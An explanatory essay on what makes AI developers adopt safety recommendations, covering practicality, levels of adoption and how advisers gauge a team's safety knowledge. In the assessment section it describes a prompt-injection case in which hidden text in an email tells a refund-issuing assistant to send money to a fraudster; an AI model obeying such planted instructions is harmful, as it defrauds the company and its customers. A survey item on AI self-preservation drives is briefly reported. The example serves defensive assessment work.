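# Realistic and practical AI safety recommendations: what makes developers adopt them

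## What counts as a realistic and practical recommendation

An AI safety recommendation is advice to the developer of an AI system to take a specific measure against harm, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release or limiting who may use it. The law sometimes backs this advice, but developers are usually free to ignore it. People who write recommendations often say that developers adopt only what is realistic and practical, and that nobody can judge this without knowing what the team already knows about safety. This claim is hard to test because "practical" can mean possible, cheap or merely convenient, and "adopt" can mean signing a pledge or changing what engineers do every week.

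### Who gives the advice and who gets it

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) asked domain experts how well various measures would work against four kinds of risk, and which ten they would prioritize. For some risks, such as disruption of critical sectors, most of the measures had the support of over half the experts. These results show developers what experts think would work, but not whether a particular company could or would carry out a measure.

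Government institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute test models and advise the companies that make them. Industry bodies also write guidance. In *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, Partnership on AI cites a "lack of practical guidance" as one reason for its work. A company's own safety staff make recommendations too. They know the code and the release calendar far better than outsiders do, but they too may have to persuade the people who run training and products.

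Developers differ in how much they can change. Frontier developers train the most capable general-purpose models and can change almost anything about them, from the training data to the terms of access. A downstream developer builds software on a model that somebody else trained. It can write instructions for the model, filter the answers and decide what the product may do, but it usually can't inspect the training data or rebuild the model. Open-source developers publish their model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone can download a copy and alter it. Partnership on AI points out that the original developer then effectively can't shut down what others build. Advice to withdraw a model if it turns out to be dangerous is therefore sensible for a company that runs the model on its own servers, but useless once a company has published the weights. Partnership on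 AI tailors its guidance to these differences through a website where a company selects its type of model and release and gets a list of practices, with the minimum ones separated from the more ambitious ones. For specialized open models, the list includes safety features that are hard to remove and light monitoring of public feedback.

Developers are free to decline most of this advice. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by over 100 experts, found that most risk management initiatives were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into legal requirements. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) examines the pledges companies made at the White House in 2023 and at the Seoul summit in 2024, along with their safety frameworks, which are published policies that tie dangerous capabilities to tests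 and safeguards. It rates these voluntary commitments as failing on four of its six criteria and strained on the other two. The companies define what safety means, judge whether they have met their own standard, and can change that standard on their own, as Anthropic did with its policy in 2026. Competition makes this worse, because when one company relaxes its standard, its rivals have a commercial reason to do the same.

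Developers' consent still matters when a rule requires a measure, because they hold most of the evidence. They know what data they used, what safety problems came up in development and how the model did on internal tests, and Bengio and colleagues note that much of this stays undisclosed. If a developer dislikes a measure and complies only superficially, outsiders will have trouble noticing.

### Realistic and practical

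A recommendation is realistic if the developer it addresses can carry it out, given that developer's methods, powers and competitors. It is practical if the developer can fit it into its work and will accept the tradeoffs.

Suppose a six-person firm sells veterinary clinics a chatbot built on another company's model. Advice to have a vet read every answer before the clinic sees it would be realistic, because the firm could hire vets and wouldn't need a new method or anyone's permission. But it would be impractical, because the clinics pay for answers in seconds and the vets' wages would use up the revenue. Advice to spend ten minutes before each update checking the model's training data for outdated drug doses would be practical, because the check would fit easily into the release checklist and the firm would gladly do it. It would also be unrealistic, because the firm has never had the training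 data and the model's maker won't share it.

The difference matters because the two problems need different fixes. The advice about training data should go to the company that trained the model. The firm should still get the advice about the vets, but in a cheaper form, perhaps having them check one answer in a hundred each week.

*Examining drivers of self‐harm guideline implementation by general practitioners* reports family doctors' criticisms of guidance on self-harm from NICE, the body that writes clinical guidelines for England. Some found the guidance unrealistic because it assumed that specialist services would be available. The guidance was also impractical. One doctor said they had neither the time nor the inclination to read all of the statements.

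Research on how clinics and hospitals adopt new treatments is much older than research on AI developers, and it makes a similar distinction in different terms. Proctor, Bunger and colleagues (2023), in *Ten years of implementation outcomes research*, define feasibility as how successfully people can use a measure in a given setting, which is close to "realistic". Their acceptability (whether the people involved find the measure agreeable) and implementation cost cover most of "practical". In the APEASE criteria, a checklist that *A scoping review of the acceptability, feasibility and effectiveness* applies to blood testing in hospitals, "practicability" means whether staff can carry out a measure as designed with the people and materials they have. Despite its name, this is closer to "realistic" than to "practical".

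The words "a cost it will accept" can make the argument circular. If the only sign that a developer would accept a cost is that it later accepted it, then every adopted measure was practical, every rejected one wasn't, and the claim that developers adopt practical measures can never be wrong. To test that claim, somebody has to estimate the cost, and the developer's tolerance for it, before the developer decides. That estimate depends partly on whether the team recognises the issue and thinks it matters to its organisation (its awareness), and on whether it has the skill and training to deal with it (its safety knowledge).

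### Four levels of adoption

Suppose a developer receives advice to red-team every new model, which means having people attack it in search of weaknesses before release. "The developer adopted this" could mean any of four things:

1. It endorses the measure, for instance by signing a statement in favour of red-teaming.
2. It writes the measure into policy, so that its own rules require red-teaming before release.
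3. It does the measure routinely, including for the small update that ships just before a holiday.
4. It does the measure well enough to reduce risk. The attackers find serious weaknesses and engineers fix them.

People can endorse advice and still not follow it. In *Perceived barriers to guideline adherence*, a survey of 260 Dutch family doctors, 97% agreed that their profession's guidelines were useful and 94% believed that the evidence behind them was sound. Yet they estimated their own adherence at 77% on average, with 94% for advice on referring patients and 57% for advice on education or rehabilitation. Because these estimates are self-reported, actual adherence may well be lower.

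Outsiders can see an AI developer's policies much more easily than its practices. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but report that, without more incident reporting and monitoring, it is hard to tell how consistently companies carry out their practices or how much those practices reduce risk. A company can, for example, red-team its models routinely but badly. The result depends on who the attackers are, what instructions they get, how many rounds they have and which tools the model can use, so a team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low.

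The health literature again uses "adoption" differently. Proctor and colleagues count both intentions and actions as adoption, and they treat fidelity (doing the thing as prescribed) and sustainability (keeping it up) as separate outcomes. A health study can therefore report high adoption when people only intend to act.

### Three readings of the claim

Strictly, "Developers adopt only what is practical" means that practicality is necessary for adoption. It could also mean that practicality is sufficient, or that it makes adoption more likely. People who use the claim tend to shift to the sufficiency reading and assume that developers will adopt a measure once it is easy enough. The same three readings apply to being realistic, but the real disagreement is about practicality. That a measure must be realistic is nearly true by definition, at least for carrying it out, because developers can't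 routinely do what they are unable to do.

The methodologist Jan Dul, quoted in *Understanding the success factors of MOOCs' retention intention*, defines a necessary cause as one whose absence nothing else can make up for, but whose presence doesn't guarantee the result. If practicality is necessary in this sense, no amount of public pressure or goodwill will get an impractical measure adopted. One clear case of a developer voluntarily doing something that looked too costly beforehand would refute the strict version of this claim.

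Few claims about organisations survive one counterexample, so a looser standard is more useful. *Judicial judgment and media sensation of violence against medical staff in China* uses one from the sociologist Charles Ragin, who scores how consistently a condition and an outcome go together. A score of 0.80 means "almost always" necessary or sufficient and 0.65 means "usually". For plain yes-or-no cases the scores are simple fractions. Here are invented figures for 100 recommendations:

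| | Adopted | Not adopted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Practical | 30 | 10 |
| Impractical | 2 | 58 |

Of the 32 adopted measures, 30 were practical, so the necessity score is 30/32, or about 0.94. Of the 40 practical measures, developers adopted 30, so the sufficiency score is 30/40, or 0.75. In this made-up world, practicality is almost always necessary for adoption but only usually sufficient. Someone who studies only adopted measures can compute the necessity score but not the sufficiency score, which also requires counting the ten practical measures that developers did not adopt.

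The score for necessity can also be misleading. If 90 of every 100 recommendations are practical, about 90% of the adopted ones will be practical even if developers choose at random. So a tester also has to check whether developers reject impractical recommendations more often than practical ones.

If developers have known about realistic, practical measures and not adopted them, then being realistic and practical is not enough to get a recommendation adopted. Health research gives strong reason to expect such cases. *Dealing with the complex dynamics of teaching hospitals*, which reviews theories of how innovations spread, reports that a clear advantage over existing practice makes an innovation easier to implement but does not guarantee adoption. *Explaining high and low performers in complex intervention trials* describes a model by Greenhalgh and colleagues with six interacting components: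 the innovation, its intended adopters, communication and influence, the organisation, the world outside it, and the process of putting the innovation in place. On that model, a well-made recommendation can still fail because of any of the other five components.

The odds reading is the most modest, and it is wrong if developers adopt practical and impractical measures at the same rate in a fair comparison. A fair comparison is difficult because an adviser who knows a team well will probably write more practical advice and also be more trusted. In a simple comparison, the effect of that trust would look like an effect of practicality. There is little direct evidence even in medicine. Of the 400 health studies that Proctor and colleagues reviewed, 21 tested any link among outcomes of this kind. Three of those tested the link between acceptability and adoption, and one tested the link between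 feasibility and adoption.

The claim that being realistic and practical is enough to get a recommendation adopted therefore looks weak. These qualities plausibly raise the odds of adoption, though there has been little direct testing, and whether they are necessary remains open. The answer probably depends on the level of adoption, since a company can easily sign a statement endorsing a measure that would be too burdensome to carry out every week. Legal penalties also change how much of a burden a developer will accept, so a counterexample to necessity should come from a developer that was free to refuse.

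The other half of the claim is that nobody can judge practicality without knowing what the team knows, and it needs a separate test. This half would be wrong if people with only public information about a developer predicted its decisions as well as people who had studied the team.

### Baum on what developers want

Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, made an early case for studying the people who receive the advice, first in a 2016 working paper and then in a journal article. *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence* (Baum, 2017) distinguishes the technical challenge of coming up with safe designs from the social challenge of getting developers to use them. Baum concluded that anyone working on the social challenge must study the social psychology of AI researchers.

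Extrinsic measures, in Baum's terms, come from outside the research community. They can be constraints, which require or forbid certain designs, or incentives, which reward or discourage them. They generally rest on the premise that developers don't want to choose the beneficial design, so they need a way to detect and punish noncompliance. Intrinsic measures try to make developers want the beneficial design. Baum's examples are social norms within the field, messengers whom researchers respect, messages framed to appeal to them, and stigma against AI that does not benefit society. A recommendation that can't be enforced is mostly an intrinsic measure, since it works only if the developer comes to want what it proposes.

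Baum thought intrinsic factors could decide whether extrinsic measures succeed, because people react to rules. Laws that make owners clean up after their dogs generally work, although the authorities rarely enforce them. A rule that people resent can backfire. Some believe that a constitutional ban on flag burning in the US would lead to more flag burning, in protest. Baum drew these analogies from other fields because there was little research on promoting beneficial AI, and the flag example is a guess about a ban that doesn't exist. The dog example still fits AI development rather well, since outsiders see little of what developers do and any rule will therefore rely heavily on willing compliance.

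The argument is weaker on who makes the decision. Baum wrote about researchers and their communities, but a company decides whether to delay a product, possibly under pressure from rivals. It can overrule a team that strongly wants a safety measure.

Clinical guideline research uses "extrinsic" and "intrinsic" differently from Baum. In *Understanding the relationship between the perceived characteristics of clinical practice guidelines*, extrinsic strategies target doctors and their workplaces, while intrinsic strategies change the guideline itself, for example its wording or design. Extrinsic strategies generally produced modest improvements in care. Rewriting a recommendation to make it more practical is intrinsic in this clinical sense, but it would be intrinsic in Baum's sense only if it made developers want the measure more.

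A later survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), included a small test of messengers and framing. AI experts rated their agreement with nine statements about AI safety before and after reading one of four short texts, assigned at random: a piece by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook; a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner; an older warning about technology by Bill Joy; or, as a baseline, a magazine article that avoided catastrophic risk. The experts received Russell's text best, which fits Baum's point about respected messengers, but none of the texts shifted opinion by a statistically significant amount. Only 87 people got past the readings, roughly 22 for each, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate effect. The texts differed in content as well as author, and Field measured what people believed after a few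 minutes' reading rather than what they would do at work.

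## Finding out what a development team knows about safety

Advisers usually find out what a team knows about safety by asking its members, but the answers are often misleading. Many people recognise a problem but can't fix it, while others could fix it but don't know the term for it or have no say over whether the fix ships. So an adviser has to choose carefully whom and what to ask, and has to watch people work to assess some skills.

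### Awareness, knowledge and attitude

Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) distinguish awareness, knowledge and attitude in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*. They write about responsible AI, the industry's name for work on fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and related aims, but the distinction applies to any safety issue. People can be aware of an issue even if handling it is someone else's job, while knowledge takes skill and training. Attitude is how much people and their organisation value dealing with the issue when it competes with goals such as speed to market.

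Suppose a company's AI assistant reads customers' emails and can issue refunds. A fraudster could hide an instruction in an email, perhaps in white text on a white background, telling the assistant to send money to the fraudster's account. This is called prompt injection. To check awareness, the adviser could ask "What could go wrong when the assistant reads an email from a stranger?" and see whether anyone raises the problem. To check knowledge, the adviser could show an engineer the assistant's design and ask where such an instruction would get through and what would stop it. To check attitude, the adviser could ask when a security fix last threatened a release date, and what happened.

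Vaguer questions mix these up. Answers to "How familiar are you with prompt injection?" reflect both awareness and self-confidence. Nearly everyone says yes to "Is it important to prevent it?" because saying yes commits them to nothing. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A team that has never heard of prompt injection may only need a demonstration, while a team that can't find the weakness needs training, an expert or a tool that requires less skill. None of these will help much if the team always puts the release date first.

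### What 161 studies of practitioners found

Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 peer-reviewed studies, from 2019 to August 2025, of people who work on AI in industry. They started with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases for more, and followed citations in both directions until they found nothing new. Interviews were the most common method, used in 106 studies with an average of 27 participants. Surveys were used in 28 and workshops in 26. Only three studies used contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch and question people as they work, and two ran controlled experiments. The literature therefore covers what practitioners tell researchers much better than what they can do.

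Awareness of responsible AI seems to have risen after 2022. In the earlier studies, many developers had not thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their work until a researcher asked, and some believed their work raised no such issues. In more recent studies, even people whose role doesn't involve responsible AI tend to describe it as a priority for their organisation.

Much of this evidence compares different groups of people. Oldfield and colleagues found in 2024 that a larger share of practitioners considered fairness important than Holstein and colleagues had found in 2019, but the samples and study designs differed. The cleanest comparison in the review is by Vaast, who interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and the same people again in 2023. They perceived a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important. The rise is probably real, since so many separate studies found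 a change in the same direction, but nobody knows how large it is. Some of it may only reflect what company policies have taught people they should say to interviewers.

Practitioners' awareness of risks also follows the law. European practitioners often attributed their awareness to the EU's data protection rules, and privacy ranked first in all four surveys that compared practitioners' concerns. An adviser should expect a team to know more about risks that regulators already ask about, but shouldn't assume that a team aware of privacy is also aware of other risks. This pattern may differ outside the West, since only nine of the 161 papers included participants from Asia.

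In about three-quarters of the papers (more than 120), practitioners often lacked the expertise and training for safety work, even when it was their job. This doesn't mean that three-quarters of practitioners lack the skills, but the finding recurs across roles and years, including in the newest studies. Complaints about a lack of organisational support are just as common.

Several of the studies found people misusing tools they thought they understood. In 2020, Kaur and colleagues observed data scientists using interpretability tools, which show how much each input contributed to a model's output. The data scientists put too much trust in charts they didn't fully understand, and used them to explain away suspicious behaviour by the model. In 2022, Deng and colleagues watched people try to make a model fair to both sexes by deleting the column that recorded sex. This often fails because other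 columns, such as occupation, can reveal much the same information. It also removes the data the team would need to check whether the model still discriminates.

Balayn and colleagues reported in 2023 that many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without knowing what each one meant, then used the metrics they had picked to argue that their model was fair. But fairness metrics can contradict each other. Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 50 people in group A and 20 in group B would repay a loan. A perfectly accurate model approves exactly those 70 people. One metric, equal opportunity, compares approval rates among people who would repay. These are 100% in both groups, so the model looks perfectly fair. Another, disparate impact, compares approval rates among all applicants. These are 50% and 20%, a ratio of 0.4, so the model looks very unfair.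 The appropriate metric depends on why the groups differ and what the law requires, and someone who doesn't know this can report whichever number looks better.

All these people knew about the issue, or they wouldn't have opened the tool. They would have counted as successes in a survey with the question "Do you use a fairness toolkit?"

Most of the 161 studies concern older kinds of machine learning, such as models that score loan applications. Deng and colleagues say it is unclear how far the findings apply to companies that build generative AI, though the few studies of generative AI suggest that the knowledge gaps are worse there. A chatbot can produce an almost unlimited range of answers, and practitioners struggle to say what a fair answer would be.

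### Developers who build on other people's models

Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) used three methods to study one population in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, so their study also shows how much the findings depend on the method. They first interviewed 18 downstream developers and discarded two of the interviews as unhelpful. Only 13 of the 667 users they contacted from Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, took part, and the other five interviewees came from their own contacts. They then surveyed 86 practitioners and classified 874 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms.

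In the survey, 86% agreed that knowledge gaps are a challenge in dealing with AI failures. The item covered any difficulty that comes from people not knowing the terms and techniques, including confusion between teams, so the figure isn't the share of developers who lack knowledge. One interviewee's example was that ordinary users don't understand a technical measure of privacy. Most of the other challenges on the list also got between 74% and 87% agreement. When the interviewers asked about challenges without giving a list, only three of the 16 people brought up knowledge gaps. The 86% is decent evidence that developers recognise the problem, but little evidence of how much they know.

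Wording caused another difficulty. When Gao and colleagues asked interviewees for their views on "AI safety", the interviewees talked about problems such as false statements by chatbots, privacy leaks and offensive output. If someone brought up superintelligence, the interviewers steered them back to concrete failures, which were the subject of the study. An adviser worried about a model helping someone make a weapon would do better to ask about that specifically, because the same developers could sincerely say that they think about AI safety and mean something else.

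Developers' descriptions of their work often didn't match what they called important. In the survey, 96% rated checking the data behind the original model as very or extremely important. But only three of the 16 interviewees described looking into what a dataset contained, and five described reading up on a model's risks before choosing it, whereas 14 described testing for failures later on. One said that many people go with Meta's models and added, "You don't really need to think too much about the ethical side." An adviser has to ask developers why they skip the data check, because the reason may be ignorance or indifference, but the check may also be unrealistic for those without access to the original training data.

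Interviewees also tested their models in very different ways. Some tried a few random questions and read the answers, while others combined automatic scores with human review. A checkbox marked "we test our model" would not show this difference, because all of them could truthfully tick it.

Gao and colleagues used the incidents to look for risks that developers overlook. Irresponsible or unintended use of the software got the lowest rating of all the concerns in the survey, 4.21 out of 5, yet it featured in 30.9% of the incidents. They conclude that developers give it too little attention. The evidence for this is rather weak, because 4.21 is still a high rating and the incidents mostly involved other people's products. The database also over-represents failures that the public can see. Problems in the original training data appear in only 0.5% of incidents, probably because a user who gets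 a bad answer can't trace it to the training data. Still, an adviser can easily find questions that the team may not have asked itself by reading about incidents in similar products.

### Whom to ask

One member of a team, or someone outside it, may hold the knowledge the team needs. One of Gao and colleagues' interviewees handled sensitive customer data but wasn't an expert in privacy law. When a question came up, he asked the legal or compliance team, and if they said no, he stopped. He would fail a test on privacy law, but the arrangement might work well. It works less well when the specialists can't make themselves understood. Deng and colleagues cite interview studies from 2021 to 2024 in which product managers and compliance staff felt unprepared to turn governance goals into something engineers could build. Engineers often lacked training in explaining fairness audit results to managers.

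So the adviser should talk to people in several roles, preferably one at a time, since a junior engineer may not contradict a manager who is in the room. Each role has something that the others can't easily supply:

- **Engineers who train or adapt the model:** which failures have they seen, and how would they notice a new one?
- **Safety and security specialists:** which of their findings did the company leave unfixed, and why?
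- **Product managers:** who can delay a release, and when did someone last do so?
- **Legal and compliance staff:** which rules do they apply, and do engineers come to them early enough?
- **Customer support and user researchers:** what do users complain about, and who hears of it? Of the practices in Gao and colleagues' survey, collecting users' feedback about failures was the least frequent.
- **Data annotators, the often outsourced workers who label training data:** which instructions seem wrong to them? Deng and colleagues found that they have few ways to raise concerns.
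- **The executive who would approve the measure:** what would they give up for it?

Researchers have mostly studied engineers, responsible AI specialists and designers. Deng and colleagues list executives, lawyers and procurement staff among the people who shape the outcome but rarely appear in studies. For an adviser, the most serious omission is probably executives, because their attitude is likely to decide whether a recommendation is adopted.

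### Choosing an instrument

| Instrument | Good for | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Survey | Awareness across a whole team, at low cost | Skill, and anything not on the questionnaire |
| Interview | Reasons, history, who decides | How common a problem is, and mistakes people don't know they make |
| Practical test | Knowledge | Whether people would have the time or permission to use it |
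| Review of documents | Official rules and past decisions | Unwritten habits, and whether anyone follows the rules |
| Observation | What people do under ordinary pressure | Rare events, and how people act when nobody is watching |

The best evidence on how far an adviser can trust what people say about their own skill comes from computer security, where researchers can check the work. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) reports an experiment in which developers, some using an AI assistant, wrote code for two security tasks. They knew that the researchers would assess its security. None of the solutions was fully secure, yet most participants were confident in theirs. On one of the tasks, setting up encrypted connections in Java, only four participants recognised that their solution was insecure.

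*The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026) found no clear relationship between 138 developers' security scores and their ratings of their own ability (the odds ratio was 0.92, with a margin of error from 0.78 to 1.09, where 1 means no relationship). Previous security experience didn't predict better scores either. Seniority was no better a guide in *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), in which researchers watched developers code with AI assistants. Only two participants caught security problems that the instructions hadn't mentioned. They differed in seniority, and one had trained before AI tools were common and the other after. Two people are too few for a strong comparison, but the result is a reason not to treat a CV as proof of skill.

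Self-reports are sometimes more accurate than this. *Measuring Student Self-Assessment against Viva-Demonstrated Mastery in a Large First-Year Programming Course* (2026) compares the programming tasks that 203 students said they had mastered with what they could demonstrate in an oral exam. No student overclaimed on the first 51 of the 60 tasks, but about 18% of the claims failed on the last nine, which were the hardest.

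The most likely reason for the difference is that the students were reporting on specific tasks, and it is usually obvious when a beginner's program doesn't work. Insecure code works until somebody attacks it, and many AI safety problems are similar, since a model with a dangerous weakness can behave normally for months. So an adviser can probably trust the answer to "Have you ever run this test?" more than the answer to "Is your model safe against this attack?", and should save practical tests for the hardest skills the recommendation requires.

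A good test of what a team knows is a practical task containing a flaw that stays hidden in normal use. In the interviews for *An Exploratory Study on the Engineering of Security Features* (2025), developers often lacked conceptual knowledge about security but still had an idea of how to build the feature in practice, so a vocabulary quiz would have underrated them. A task that people pass by getting the feature to run would overrate them, because a security feature can appear to work while lacking something essential.

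The easiest source of such a task is a real flaw from an old version of the team's product. People should have the tools they normally use, including AI assistants, so that the test reflects how they work. The adviser should set the pass mark beforehand and report results by role rather than by name, or people will treat the exercise as an exam and may refuse to take part. Reading the team's documents first avoids taking up people's time with questions the documents already answer. A short survey and a few interviews can then show which skills are worth testing. Observation takes a lot of time and is best kept for cases where the other results conflict.

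### An invented team of twenty

Suppose 20 engineers work on the assistant described earlier, which reads email and issues refunds. An adviser surveys them, and 18 tick "I am aware of prompt injection and consider it a serious risk to our product."

From this result alone, the adviser would reasonably conclude that the team understands the problem and just needs a routine. The adviser would recommend that every engineer check their own changes for prompt injection before release and sign a checklist. This looks very practical because it needs no training, no new staff and perhaps ten minutes per change. The adviser might add a short talk for the two people who didn't tick the box.

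Suppose the adviser also gives everyone an old version of the assistant with a known weakness, and an hour to find it and propose a fix that works. Six people pass, so at least 12 of the 18 "aware" engineers failed. Under the checklist, 14 of the 20 engineers would be signing off their own work without being able to find and fix this kind of flaw. The company would be using the checklist routinely, but not well enough to reduce risk much.

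The better recommendation is to send any change that affects what the assistant reads, or what it may do, to one of the six who passed. If there are 30 such changes a month and each review takes an hour, each reviewer would spend five hours a month on them. This takes more time than the checklist, but the company might well accept it. A compromise in which two randomly chosen engineers review each change would be much weaker. The chance that neither is among the six is 14/20 × 13/19, or about 48%, so nearly half the changes would go out without a competent review.

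A test with only one flaw to find is a small sample of a person's skill, and a good engineer might miss it on a bad day, so the adviser should set a second task before anyone becomes a permanent reviewer. The test doesn't measure attitude. If the interviews show that the product manager overrules reviewers before every big launch, the recommendation also has to address who may delay a release.

### AI researchers and frontier companies

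Surveys of AI researchers have mostly relied on self-ratings. In 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*) surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences. On a five-point scale of familiarity with AI safety, 3% chose the lowest point (never heard of it) and 15% chose the highest (had worked on it). Most (68%) thought the field should give safety more priority. But the survey defined safety so broadly, as anything that makes systems more robust or more trustworthy, that a high rating could reflect familiarity with very different things.

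Field asked 111 experts about specific terms instead. These are the shares who said they knew each one well or fairly well:

| Term | Meaning | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The alignment problem | Getting AI systems to pursue human values and interests reliably | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising systems that become more capable than people | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | Agents with different goals tend to want the same means, such as their own survival | 21% |
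| Coherent extrapolated volition | Having AI pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 8% |

By contrast, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Knowing a term is a poor measure of knowing the idea, so this may not be the same pattern of high concern and low knowledge seen in industry. For instance, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs. This is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, so quite a few people apparently held the idea without knowing its name. The same applies to the survey's machine learning terms. 
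For example, 43% had at most heard of "empirical risk minimization", the textbook name for fitting a model to minimize its average error on the training data, which most of them have surely done.

Field's choice of terms is also dated. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that agent foundations, the most theoretical branch, fell from 17.6% of AI safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, while robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling together rose from 18% to 60%. Instrumental convergence and coherent extrapolated volition come from the older theoretical tradition, so someone excellent at current safety work could do badly on half of Field's list. His sample is also a weak guide to companies, because only about 10% of the people he contacted responded, and 16% of respondents, or about 18 people, worked in industry.

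There is even less evidence about frontier companies. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI that automates AI research. Seven worked at frontier companies and four had done so before. All seven current employees said the subject was regularly discussed at work, with encouragement from their leaders, while academics often said they had given it little thought. This suggests high awareness of one risk at frontier companies. But 182 people were invited, those who accepted may well have been the most interested, and the study did not test what they could do about the risk.

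Other evidence from inside these companies concerns employees' attitudes. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) reported significant worries among staff about the safety of their work. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development, according to Fortune (2026). A signature shows that someone is concerned, but not whether they could design a good test for a dangerous ability. The signers were also self-selected, so the letter can't show how common the concern is among their colleagues.

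No published study appears to have tested what a frontier company's staff know about safety, and Deng and colleagues name these companies as a gap in the research. The companies may measure it themselves, but their public documents barely mention it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) credits only xAI's framework with any mention of surveying employees, and that survey asks for their views on future developments in AI rather than what they know about safety.

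This lack of data doesn't mean that the staff lack knowledge. Some of them do safety research for a living and will know far more than an adviser about many technical questions. They also know facts about their own company that outsiders can only learn by asking. For *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked companies about their safety practices, including whether outside safety tests came before or after the company's own staff began using a new model widely. One company said before, one said after, and another said only some of the tests came before. An adviser who recommends "outside testing before release" could easily miss that staff at one of these companies were already using the model widely by the time the tests were finished. Outsiders may come to know even less about internal use. Of the 20 people who gave Field and colleagues a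 clear answer, ten expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and four expected companies to release them publicly.

Official questionnaires give an incomplete picture because companies choose what to disclose. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), one company preferred not to answer and at least one other had a policy that it didn't publish. Conversations with individual employees can fill some of the gaps, within the limits of what they may share. But knowledge of safety varies within a frontier company. An engineer on the billing system may know no more about dangerous capabilities than an engineer anywhere else, so the adviser still has to find out who would carry out the measure. It is often most useful to ask safety staff which parts of the recommendation the company already follows, and which it has tried and dropped.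 A team that gave up on a test last year because of repeated false alarms won't take it up again just because an outsider recommends it.

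## Whether more knowledge leads to adoption

Studies of software developers and doctors suggest that information alone changes what people do only a little, because a team needs several other things before it can act. Explaining a risk is still an adviser's natural response when a team doesn't understand it, and it takes few resources and draws few objections.

### Five steps from knowing to doing

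Take the earlier recommendation that a competent engineer review every change to what an email assistant reads or may do. Before this can happen routinely:

1. The team has to be aware that prompt injection is a problem for its product.
2. Somebody has to be able to find the weaknesses.
3. The people who decide have to believe that the reviews are worth the trouble.
4. The reviewer needs permission to hold up a release.
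5. The reviewer needs time for the reviews.

Suppose 100 companies get this advice. Of these, 90 are aware of the problem, 45 of the 90 have a competent reviewer, 36 of the 45 think the reviews worthwhile, 18 of the 36 let the reviewer stop a release, and 9 of the 18 free up the hours and so adopt the measure. An information campaign that reached the 10 unaware companies would raise adoption from 9 companies to 10, if the proportions at the later steps stayed the same. Finding the hours at all 18 companies that let the reviewer stop a release would raise it to 18. These figures are invented, but the same reasoning applies whenever most companies already know about the problem and get stuck at later steps.

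*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) discusses real failures at different steps. The developers of a US healthcare model worried about bias, but they used the cost of past care as a measure of how ill patients were. Black patients spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers were aware of bias but lacked the skill to see it in their own design. Before the Challenger space shuttle exploded in 1986, a few engineers had both the awareness and the skill. They warned repeatedly that it was dangerous to launch in temperatures colder than the rockets were designed for, but they couldn't stop the launch.

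If a company sets up its release software so that no change ships without a second person's approval, even an engineer who has never heard of prompt injection will take part in the reviews. But someone with authority has to be convinced of the rule first, and an engineer who doesn't see the point may approve changes without reading them.

### What information does on its own

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports one of the few experiments on this with software developers. The ACM, a large professional society for computing, intends its code as a basis for ethical decisions. The researchers recruited 63 students and 105 professionals and asked them to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. They told 78 participants, chosen at random, that the company's culture rested on the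 ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. The other 90 read only that the culture rested on strong ethical standards. Everyone then faced 11 dilemmas, many based on questions developers had posted online, and chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

The code of ethics made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, among students or professionals. In one dilemma, developers could either copy data onto a personal drive to finish work at home or stay late at the office. Among professionals, 41 of the 49 who had seen the code chose to stay late, as did 47 of the 56 who hadn't, which is 84% in both groups. The result didn't change without the two students who had neither opened the full code nor spent at least 30 seconds on the page about the company.

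This experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. Both groups heard that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment measured only what the code added to that message. With 49 professionals in one group and 56 in the other, it had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the code changed at least about 27 in every 100 answers. Participants also said what they would do, which may differ from what they do at work. Several earlier experiments in other fields found fewer unethical decisions among people who saw a code, while others found no effect. A code of ethics is also much vaguer than a recommendation to take a specific measure.

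A more encouraging result came from a dilemma about writing software to cheat a test. It resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which diesel cars cut their emissions only when they detected an inspection. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal afterwards had been willing to write the software, while the other students were more willing (p = 0.013). McNamara and colleagues suggest that stories about well-known failures might work better than codes of ethics. But they didn't randomly assign who knew the story, so the difference may simply be that students who follow the news are more cautious.

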